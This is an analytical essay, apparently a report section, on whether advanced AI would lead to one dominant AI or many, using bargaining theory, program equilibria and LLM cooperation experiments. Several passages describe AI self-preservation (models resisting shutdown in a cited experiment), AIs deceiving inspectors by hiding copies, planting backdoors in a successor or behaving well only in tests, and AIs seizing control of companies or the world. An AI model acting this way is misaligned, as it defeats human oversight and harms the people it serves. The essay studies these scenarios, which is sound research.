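Better AI does not automatically give anyone control of the world. In a note published with Grace's summary, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them. A small group that keeps its invention to itself will usually do further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to out-compete everyone else. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, a modest share of world output. A company with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase to produce the same amount.

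One reader replied that a project needn't out-produce the whole world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what it needs. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs. He made an exception for cases where the relative value of different resources changes suddenly. If AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

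Grace adds that AI as a whole could be far more capable than humanity without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage. A company might build an AI that is the most powerful technology in the world and sell copies to thousands of customers, who would use them for different and often conflicting purposes. The company would then be unable to direct most of the copies.

Conquest also destroys much of what the conqueror wants. *Paths to singleton* points out that people are often a country's or company's most valuable resource, which is partly why strong countries and companies don't take everything from weaker ones. An AI could avoid some of this loss by running copies of itself on captured computers. But its victims could make their computers useless to it, and a coalition could punish the AI before it had gained enough to defend itself.

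The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is a useful comparison. One commenter on Grace's summary thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. The United States didn't try. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an opportunity, partly because people are more averse to risk. A government would probably decline a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average result might accept it.

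In his review, Kokotajlo noted that he and Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. They disagreed about corporations, but Kokotajlo expected a corporation to gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, all with the help of advanced AI, rather than go to war with it. He usually also imagined that AIs had already taken over the corporation. Influence over officials could matter more to such a company than the size of its technical lead.

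### What rivals do before the gap opens

In the accelerating case with a three-month lead, rivals have more than two years before the leader's AI is twice as efficient as theirs. They could use this time to catch up, form an alliance, cut off the leader's supplies, or attack. Bostrom expected governments to monitor or take over AI projects if they thought an intelligence explosion was coming. But they might miss a small secret project, or believe companies and academics who told them the research was harmless. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis. The LessWrong commenter thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a large enough head start, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

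Rivals may also start self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse this choice for two parties, which could be companies or countries. Each party that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both parties. The following table shows one party's payoff in several versions of the game.

| | Both start | It starts alone | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
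|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, damage adds up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 0.75, damage adds up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| r = 1.5, damage adds up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| r = 1.5, damage does not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so a party gains by starting if r is below 1. But if r is above 0.5, both parties are worse off when both start than when neither does. Between 0.5 and 1, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. If r is above 1, even a party that cares only about itself loses by starting.

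In the bottom row, two projects are no more dangerous than one. This would be the case if, for example, either every self-improving AI would end humanity or none would, and nobody knew which. A party then does better by holding back if the other holds back, but if the other starts, the danger exists anyway, so it does better to start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a party does better by starting if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start. If r were 10, that threshold would be 90%.

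Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. He finds it odd that anyone would end up in the worse outcome of the stag hunt, since both parties could choose not to start. His best explanation is that AI developers have always pushed ahead with less dangerous methods, so each expects the others to do the same with this one.

Fear of domination gives the parties another reason to start. Conitzer's payoffs include no extra loss for a party that the other leaves behind. If we add a loss of 1, a party in the third row that holds back while the other starts gets −2.5, which is worse than the −2 it gets if both start. A party that expects the other to start should therefore start too, even though the technology is no safer and starting was always a mistake without the added loss. The same fear could lead a party to sabotage or attack its rival while the gap is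 still small.

In practice, a laboratory hands over its research to AI gradually, and many such attempts may fail, so rivals may not agree on whether self-improvement has started. Conitzer suggests that people could make the decision to start it more clear-cut by drawing a red line in advance.

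## How separate AIs could merge or keep agreements

A party that fears domination may attack while it can still win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents ever fight. Fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon wrote about states, but the argument applies equally to two AIs competing for computing power.

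Suppose AI A has a 60% chance of winning a conflict with AI B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize's value by fighting. If they fight, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50% of the prize and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30%. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50% and 70% is therefore better for both. In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses, as shares of the prize, are c_A and c_B, A's share in these splits ranges from p − c_A to p + c_B, so a more destructive conflict widens the range.

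A very weak party would gain little from this kind of bargaining. If one side were certain to win a conflict while losing almost nothing, it would accept only splits that gave it almost everything. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage therefore has little material reason to bargain, and such deals are mainly useful between rivals that can still hurt each other.

Some prizes are hard to divide, but rivals can usually solve this with payments or a lottery. Fearon mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize would match A's odds in a war and avoid the damage. As Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

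### Why rivals fight anyway

Fearon found two main reasons why rational opponents fail to reach a deal. One is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. If A and B were both certain of winning, each would expect 90% of the prize from a conflict, and no split could satisfy them both. They could compare evidence, but revealing a plan to win makes it less likely to work. For instance, an AI that had found a flaw in its rival's security might be able to prove this only by revealing the flaw, which the rival would then fix.

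The other reason is that no authority can make the parties keep an agreement. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% next year. A will then expect 80% of the prize from a conflict and B will expect nothing, so A can demand a new split that gives it at least 80%. B therefore expects 30% from fighting now but at most 20% from keeping the peace. B has little reason to trust A's promise to stick to a 60–40 split, because A will gain by breaking it.

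This can happen even if A is neither hostile nor deceptive and both sides agree on all the facts. In Fearon's model, the declining party attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. He gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it could not have bound itself to keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war on its own.

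Powell derived a general condition for such failures. The two sides cannot keep the peace if power shifts within one period by more than they would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 30 percentage points and the saving is 20. This assumes that a single year matters little compared with the whole future. If it matters more, A can compensate B while the shift is under way.

To see how much time this takes, suppose the prize is a stream of income, such as the earnings of a group of data centres, and each year's income is worth 5% of the value of everything still to come. A lets B keep all the income until the shift ends, then gives B 20%, the most A would concede rather than fight. The table shows what B can expect from peace, as a share of the prize's total value.

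| Time for A's chance to rise from 60% to 90% | B's share if it keeps the peace | B's share if it fights now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% | 30% |
| 2 years | 28% | 30% |
| 3 years | 31% | 30% |
| 6 years | 41% | 30% |

Peace becomes the better choice for B if the shift takes about two and a half years or longer. If A kept everything once it was strong, B would need about seven years of income for peace to be the better choice. These invented figures illustrate how takeoff speed affects cooperation. When growth accelerates, even a constant lead in time can become a large advantage within months, before the leader has given its rival much in return for peace. Faster negotiation would not solve this, because A and B already understand each other perfectly but A has no way to bind itself to an agreement.

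A could instead limit its own rise. If it gave B enough chips to hold A's chance of winning at 75% next year, B could get up to 35% of the prize peacefully, which is better for B than fighting now. Similarly, European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains.

Transfers like this can create another problem, because whoever hands over chips is weaker in the next negotiation. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which this does not lead to war as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War can follow when a single concession changes the balance a lot, as when a state gives up a mountain pass that protects it. The equivalent for AIs might be the only factory that makes an essential component, because two AIs could trade ordinary chips a few at a time but could not hand over half of such a factory.

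A large advantage from striking first can also make every agreement between two rivals unstable. Suppose A would win with a probability of 75% if it attacked first but only 45% if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A would then need at least 65% of the prize to leave B alone, and B would need at least 45%, for a total of 110%. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem has often been enough to cause a war between states, but it could be more serious between AIs if a surprise cyberattack could disable most of a rival's computers.

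### One successor with agreed goals

A merger would prevent broken promises by leaving no separate parties to break them. A and B would build one successor, give it all their resources, and shut themselves down or put themselves under its control. Even if A's methods would have improved faster than B's, no separate A would remain to demand a better deal, and the successor would benefit from those methods. A merger would also free the resources A and B would otherwise use to guard against each other. Powell notes that the need to keep guarding can lead to war, if arming forever to deter an attack would take more resources than trying to remove the threat once.

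The successor needs a rule for weighing the two sets of goals. The economist John Harsanyi proposed adding them up. Let U_A and U_B be utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is by A's goals and by B's. The successor then chooses whatever gives the highest expected value of

w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B

where w_A and w_B are fixed weights. If A and B agree about how likely the results of each action are, then every efficient policy maximises a sum of this form for some choice of weights. Efficient here means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

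A successor that gives equal weight to the goals of two AIs, A and B, can serve both better than dividing everything in half would. If A cared only about what happened in space and B only about what happened on Earth, each would get nearly everything it wanted. The gain is smaller when both want the same resources, and there is none if whatever is good for one is equally bad for the other.

A small change in the agreed weights can produce a very different outcome, because a party's weight is not the share it will receive. In *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot divides a cake between two people, who each get a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. With weights of 0.6 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, the robot cuts the cake in half, since this gives a weighted total of 20, compared with 18 for giving it all to the first person. With weights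 of 0.7 and 0.3, the first person gets the whole cake. The parties would therefore need to work out the consequences of the weights before they signed.

Harsanyi's rule also doesn't specify which weights to use. One way to choose them is the bargaining solution John Nash published in 1950, which selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. In the original example, A gets 50% by fighting and B gets 30%. If A's share under the deal is x, the product is (x − 50) · (70 − x), which is largest when x is 60. A then gets 60% and B 40%, each ten points more than by fighting. The result does not depend on the units each party uses to measure its utility, which is useful for AIs whose goals have no common scale.

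Nash's solution reflects bargaining power, not fairness. If A and B waited until A's chance of winning had risen to 90%, the same calculation would give A 90% and B 10%, so A would like to wait. But if B knows about A's coming breakthrough and would attack rather than wait, A's alternative to a merger is a conflict now, from which it expects only 50%. A merger on 60–40 terms is then better for both, provided neither can undo it later. If A can keep the breakthrough secret, B won't know to insist on a merger now.

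### Betting on disagreements

Fixed weights stop being efficient when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose the successor will be able to observe some event, such as a new chip design working, that A thinks is 90% likely and B thinks is 10% likely. An even split gives each party 50% of the control over their combined resources. The successor could instead give all the control to A if the event happens and to B if it doesn't. Each party then expects 90% of the control on average, so both prefer the bet.

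Critch and Russell's cake example works the same way. One person is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from half a cake. No robot that kept the same weights on their utilities throughout could offer both of them 27.

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient successor must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must adjust each party's weight as evidence comes in. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the successor then observed. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gave an event a probability of 0.9 while B gave it 0.1. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one.

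Milder disagreements can have a large effect if they continue. If A assigns a 60% probability to each of ten independent observations, B assigns 40%, and all ten occur, A's weight ends up about 58 times B's. B might have accepted these terms because it believed such a run was very unlikely.

Both parties expect to gain from a bet, but the shares of control they expect add up to 180%, and there is only 100% to share. Differences of belief can therefore make a merger easier to agree on but harder to keep, because the loser of the bet has a strong reason to back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the parties still honour the contract after its bets are settled. Their model also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and the successor's exact policy, and it leaves out anything the parties do after creating the successor. These would all be serious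 weaknesses in a merger between AIs that distrusted each other.

Capable AIs may also have fewer disagreements to bet on. Fearon cites Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If A and B shared all their data, many of their disagreements might disappear. Without sharing, each would have to consider what the other might know about the chip design before betting on it.

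### Promises in readable code

People usually decide whether to trust a promise by looking at the other party's reputation or the penalty for breaking it. Computer programs might have another way, since one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. For example, two rivals deciding whether to start self-improvement can face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Each player could submit a program that reads the opponent's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

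A simple program could cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. This approach is fragile because it depends on the program's text, not its behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make both defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

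*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a more flexible method based on mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each one's decision seems to depend on the other's.

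Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a logical system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of it exists, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so the theorem applies and a proof of the statement exists. Both programs find it and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

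This also works when the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits opponents that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues admit that such programs often need far too much computation to be practical. But a version that limits the length of the proofs it searches for can cooperate if the limit is high enough.

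These results show that AIs could in principle make binding promises without courts or police, but the evidence from practice is less encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code. The three most successful entries ignored the code and played randomly. Glass considers it hopeless to formally verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent.

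Language models can often predict what a program will do without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right up to 88% of the time. In another experiment, AI agents wrote new programs after reading their opponents' programs from the previous game, and agents told to deceive did not do substantially better than the others. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but even a small error rate is dangerous when an AI is making a one-time decision about whether to hand over everything it has.

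Glass's game used ordinary English instead of code. Each player submitted a short document describing when it would share money with another player, and a language model read both documents and applied them. Strategies that shared with cooperators and refused to share with exploiters did best. The strategy of always being selfish came last of nine in his first tournament. But the language model carried out whatever each document said, so the game left out the main difficulty with real AIs, which is that they could publish one strategy and follow another.

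### When the code is a neural network

Today's most capable AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Even if A gave B all its weights, B couldn't tell from them how A would behave after a merger. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast opaque neural weights with ordinary code, which people can inspect and sometimes formally verify. A proof like FairBot's would need a precise mathematical description of what A will do, and nobody can yet extract one from a large network.

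B could run a copy of A in thousands of simulated negotiations instead. This would catch an AI that often breaks its promises, but not one that recognises the simulations and waits for a real opportunity to cheat. A would also be giving its rival a working copy of its most valuable technology. If the merger then failed, B might have gained more from the inspection than it could have from the deal.

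Two AIs, A and B, might do better to make promises through a separate, much simpler program. For example, a short program could control access to a data centre and give B half of the computing time whatever A said. Both AIs could check every line, and they would need to understand only the program and its hardware, not each other's minds. The promise would hold only while the data centre was secure, and it would cover only what the program controlled. A could still break in and take B's computing time, or pursue its aims somewhere else.

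Any method that inspects only the AI presented for inspection can miss hidden copies. AI A could let AI B read its code, agree to a merger and shut itself down while a copy kept running on a hidden server. A file of weights fits on a few storage drives, so B could hardly search everywhere a copy might be. Large numbers of chips are much harder to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, so B would do better to account for the chips than for the copies. A hidden copy without many chips would be weak at first, though it might later steal or rent more.

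### Building the successor together

Two AIs that can't inspect each other's internals could still merge by jointly supervising the construction of a successor. Both would check the training program and data, watch the computers running the training, and test the result before transferring any resources to it. Each would need to trust this process but not the other AI, much as two companies building a shared factory might each keep inspectors on site. No one has demonstrated that this method works between capable AIs.

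The largest gap is that supervising the training does not guarantee the outcome. If people or AIs cannot reliably read goals from a finished network, A and B cannot be sure that their successor has the agreed mixture of goals, or even either party's goals. Both would want to avoid such an accident, but either might also try to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that would later make the successor favour its side. AIs well beyond human ability might understand networks well enough to solve both problems. They would also be better at designing backdoors, and nobody knows which skill would improve faster.

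Joint construction doesn't make the parties honest about what they want. In the Nash calculation, A gets 60% of the prize because both sides believe it has a 60% chance of winning. If A convinced B that the figure was 70%, its share would rise to 70%, so each side has an incentive to exaggerate. But if both exaggerate, they may lose the deal. If A insisted that its chance was 75% and B that its own was 60%, A would claim at least 65% of the prize and B at least 50%, and no split could satisfy both.

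An AI can misstate its goals in a similar way. If B does not care what happens to the Moon, it can pretend to care and then give up its claim in return for something it wants. AIs could prevent such bluffs by reading each other's goals directly, but this might encourage a more elaborate bluff. Before the inspection, B could build a negotiator that sincerely cared about the Moon and send that negotiator in its place. The inspectors would find nothing dishonest in the negotiator, so they would have to examine how B made it.

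A and B could reduce these risks by merging in stages. Each might transfer 1% of its chips to the successor, watch how it behaves, and continue only if both were satisfied. Small steps also avoid sudden shifts in the balance of power between A and B, consistent with Powell's analysis, and limit what either can lose to early deception. But each transfer strengthens the successor and weakens A and B. At some point the successor could refuse to return the chips, and A and B would then have to rely on it actually having the goals they agreed on.

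## Whether many AIs would stay separate over several years

When A and B negotiate a merger, each is a single party with one set of goals. Real AIs are harder to count. A company can run a million copies of one model at once, and each copy can have its own task, instructions and memory. Counting machines doesn't help much because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, an AI can move between machines or split into several, and one machine can run several models.

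### What counts as one AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose counting AIs by their goals. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty, who are for practical purposes a single agent if they share all their goals. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crime does not deter Betty. But if both are equally happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crime, and a court can deter them only by punishing both.

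Identical copies can be rivals by this standard. Suppose a million copies of a model each want to control as many chips as possible. They have the same weights and would describe their goal in the same words, but a chip that one copy controls is unavailable to the others. If each copy instead wanted a particular company to have the chips, it wouldn't care which copy obtained them.

The number of parties also depends on who owns the copies and how well the owners control them.

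| What a million copies of one model do | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| All work towards one owner's aims | 1 |
| Each works faithfully for one of a thousand rival customers | About 1,000 |
| Each wants resources for itself | Up to 1 million |
| All secretly share a goal while they work for rival customers | 1 |

A government that counted owners would see a thousand competitors in both the second and the last row. To distinguish the two cases, it would have to know the copies' goals, and Arbel and colleagues note that behaviour is a poor guide to those. Two copies can act alike for different reasons, or act differently in pursuit of the same goal.

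There is a little evidence that some models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by the research group Palisade, in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed and that they would never run again. This might mean that models resist shutdown less when other copies survive. But that message also drew attention to self-preservation, which could have increased their resistance by itself.

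Copies of an AI with separate memories may believe different things about the world, which makes it harder for them to act together even when their goals are identical. If they share what they learn, it can make sense to treat the whole group as one AI. *AGIs as collectives* compares such a group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Millions of people who learned from one another were able to take over the world, though no single human was clever enough to do so.

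### Why copies might replace everyone else

In many industries, companies benefit from size, for instance because they can spread the cost of a factory over more products. But large organisations also have internal conflicts. Managers have to monitor their staff, departments hide bad news, and people protect their own careers. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the costs of these conflicts rise faster than the number of employees and eventually stop companies from growing. He argued that a company staffed entirely by AIs that shared the chief executive's goals would avoid almost all of these costs. He saw no reason why the most efficient economy wouldn't be one in which copies of a single AI controlled everything.

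An owner could run more copies of its AI and take over more of the economy. This would require neither a bargain between AIs nor goals that anyone could write down as a utility function.

One of the gains Wei Dai mentions comes from combining monopolies. Suppose one company makes chips for $2,000 each and sells them to another, which sells the use of them to the public. Nobody would pay $10,000 per chip, and each $1,000 below that price attracts buyers for another 1,000 chips. If each company sets the price that earns it the most, the chipmaker charges $6,000, the second company charges $8,000, and they sell 2,000 chips for a combined profit of $12 million. A single company doing both jobs would charge $6,000, sell 4,000 chips and make $16 million.

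But two separate companies could get the same result with a better contract. The chipmaker could sell its chips at cost and charge a fixed fee of, say, $10 million. Each company would then earn $2 million more than before. AIs that were good at making and keeping agreements could get many of the benefits of size this way, so the skills that would let them merge would also give them less need to.

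Wei Dai also thought that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused. But if several countries with similar AIs did this, each would be more unified internally and there would still be just as many rivals. Economies of scale lead to a single winner only if one party can exploit them much better or sooner than the rest.

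### Groups of self-sacrificing copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described a closer kind of unity, the superorganism, which is a group of related brain emulations whose members would accept deletion if it served the group's aims. A brain emulation is a program that would imitate a particular person's brain well enough to do that person's work.

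Such a group could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy of that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might make emulations several times more productive on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Emulations that valued their own survival would resist. If competition drove wages down to the cost of computing, these emulations might be unable to pay for the computers they ran on, because superorganisms would outbid them.

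Superorganisms could also be more dangerous in a war. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Attacking would be a disaster for individuals who wanted to live, but a superorganism might accept the same losses because it could replace its lost members with new copies once it had built enough hardware.

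Much of the productivity argument doesn't carry over to language models. They don't get tired, and every developer can already start a fresh copy for each conversation, so this gives no group an advantage. Shulman's point about trust is more relevant. If tests show that one saved version of an AI is loyal, its owner can staff a bureaucracy with copies of it and replace them regularly, before experience changes their goals. Human organisations have no comparable way to stay united as they grow.

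Shulman thought the same method could help separate superorganisms enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any member of a team could raise the alarm. To keep the inspectors from passing on secrets, the organisers would allow them only short, public messages and regularly return them to their saved states. Enough treaties of this kind could amount to a singleton.

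### How many AIs could become one later

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a world that starts with many superintelligent systems could still end up with a singleton. One route is a second technological transition, large enough to give one of the systems a decisive strategic advantage that none of them gained in the first. For example, a balanced world of brain emulations might later produce a single AI of a much better design. The other route is a treaty, which the parties might want in order to prevent wars and arms races. Bostrom (2005) explains in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton must be able to prevent threats from within, so an ordinary treaty that members are free to leave would not be enough.

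The balance among many AIs has to survive every such transition, because it ends if a singleton forms even once. If there were a 5% chance each year that someone gained a decisive advantage, the chance that several independent powers remained would be 77% after five years and 60% after ten. At 20% a year, the figures would be 33% and 11%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it would probably be higher during a takeoff, when major inventions come close together.

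### Specialists, services and owners

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that both evolution and human organisations produce close unity on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of a brain share goals more than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Emulations that work on different tasks would learn different things, and their learning might not be easy to combine in a single mind. A group that kept restarting copies of one general-purpose emulation would innovate less, and the copy with the best average performance might be worse at every task than that task's specialist.

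Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the coordination Shulman wanted. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from outsiders. Applying those existing rights among copies would take little extra effort, while making sure that millions of copies still shared the same goals might take a lot.

Large language models have weakened the part of this argument about skills, since one model can now write software, translate and answer legal questions. Specialised AIs also need not be independent of one another. Liver cells and nerve cells are very different, but they belong to the same body and can't live independently. Specialist AIs would stay separate only if their work also gave them different goals or owners.

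Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as many specialised services with no aims of their own. Each performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a protein, for example, and another might check the design. In Drexler's account, the services could together do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, without any of them pursuing long-term goals in the world. The parties that might merge or fight would be the people and organisations using the services, not the AIs.

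Companies already sell AI agents that are less bounded than the services Drexler describes. Arbel and colleagues point out that these agents make many decisions that nobody reviews, and that people use them to avoid making those decisions themselves. A customer who wants a business run for a year will probably prefer one agent that pursues the goal to many services that need instructions. Drexler describes well how developers could organise AI, but this will happen only if enough of them choose to do it.

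Competing owners are a simpler reason to expect separate AIs. A company won't let its AI give the company's chips to a joint successor unless the company gains from the deal. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the "A-corp", that could keep the boundaries between owners clear even when AIs make most of the decisions. An A-corp would be owned by humans and run by AIs, and it could hold property and be sued. The AIs running an A-corp would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because if they chose wrongly, they could lose the money and computing power they needed. Badly run A-corps would go out of business, and each of the survivors would behave like a single agent. But A-corps could merge as ordinary companies do, and one could buy the others.

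### Drift and coalitions

A group of copies may also split because its members change. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on whether the future will have one dominant AI or many, suggests that AIs will keep revising their opinions as they learn from experience and from one another. In a large group, this could cause trouble even if it rarely changed a copy's goals. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per day of acquiring goals hostile to the rest, about one copy would turn hostile every day, and after three years there would be about 1,100. Restoring every copy to a saved state each night would remove each hostile copy within a day. It would also erase what the copies had learned unless they kept notes, and the notes could spread the hostile goals.

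Separate AIs can also form a coalition to stop one of them from taking over. Suppose four AIs have 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the world's military and economic power. The largest could defeat any one of the others, but any two of the others together would be stronger. It could respond by allying with the smallest, which would leave two blocs with 50% each. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes players of strategy video games ending up in this position, with two balanced alliances in permanent conflict, and predicts that AIs will keep a leader in check in a similar way.

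The comparison exaggerates the conflict, because players in these games usually care only about winning, while AIs could gain from trade whatever their rank. It may also exaggerate how reliable coalitions are, since the three smaller AIs have to recognise the danger in time, trust one another, and agree on who bears the burden of resisting.

### What groups of language models do

Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas by having language models play games economists use to study cooperation. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes found that social norms could emerge among AI agents as they interacted repeatedly and were selected over generations. Later experiments compared more models and showed that cooperation can easily fail.

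Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven took part, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in, so it gained by contributing nothing, even though all the agents were better off when everyone contributed. Agents could also join a group whose members had the option of spending a further 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. An agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

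| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Seven copies of o1-mini clearly didn't act as one party, although they had the same weights. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than ordinary ones. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, which complicates that conclusion. Its payoffs still fell, and at high effort the agents did worse than if nobody had contributed. Contributions of 12.6 should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens, so the agents probably lost around ten tokens each per round by punishing one another. The experiment is weak evidence of how newer reasoning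 models behave, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and results varied a lot between runs.

Experiments often use copies of one model in each group, as *The Memory Curse* (2026) does in four games. Such experiments can't show what happens when AIs from different developers meet. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed groups as well, in 3,950 games with five models. Each game had six players, who started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ended below its target of 120 units, all the players risked losing whatever they had kept. A player's fair share of the target was 2 units per round.

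Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the group's payment target in every game. Six copies of Qwen3-235B reached it in only 2% of games, because they usually paid their share for nine rounds and then almost all paid nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen copy joined five Gemini copies, the group succeeded in 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 tended to pay more than necessary, so they could still reach the target without the missing payment. Cooperation with no margin for error can therefore fail when a single different AI joins.

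Much of the cooperation was also closer to habit than strategy. Four of the five models paid about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several correctly identified which choice had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but hardly changed their behavior. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's zero-risk contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. AIs that cooperate by default may stop if an owner gives them a more selfish goal.

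Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied the strategies of those that earned more. The result depended on the number of agents. Within a single group, the agent that contributes least always keeps the most, so in a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk of loss, the groups that selection favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random.

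In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Suppose the risk is 90% and one Qwen copy makes its group fail by withholding its last 2 units. On average, the Qwen copy keeps 2.2 units and each Gemini copy keeps 2, whereas every copy in an all-Gemini group keeps 20. Qwen does slightly better than its partners, but Gemini does far better on average once most Gemini copies are in successful groups. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tries every combination of its models, likewise treats an AI's performance in such games as measurable only against a particular population.

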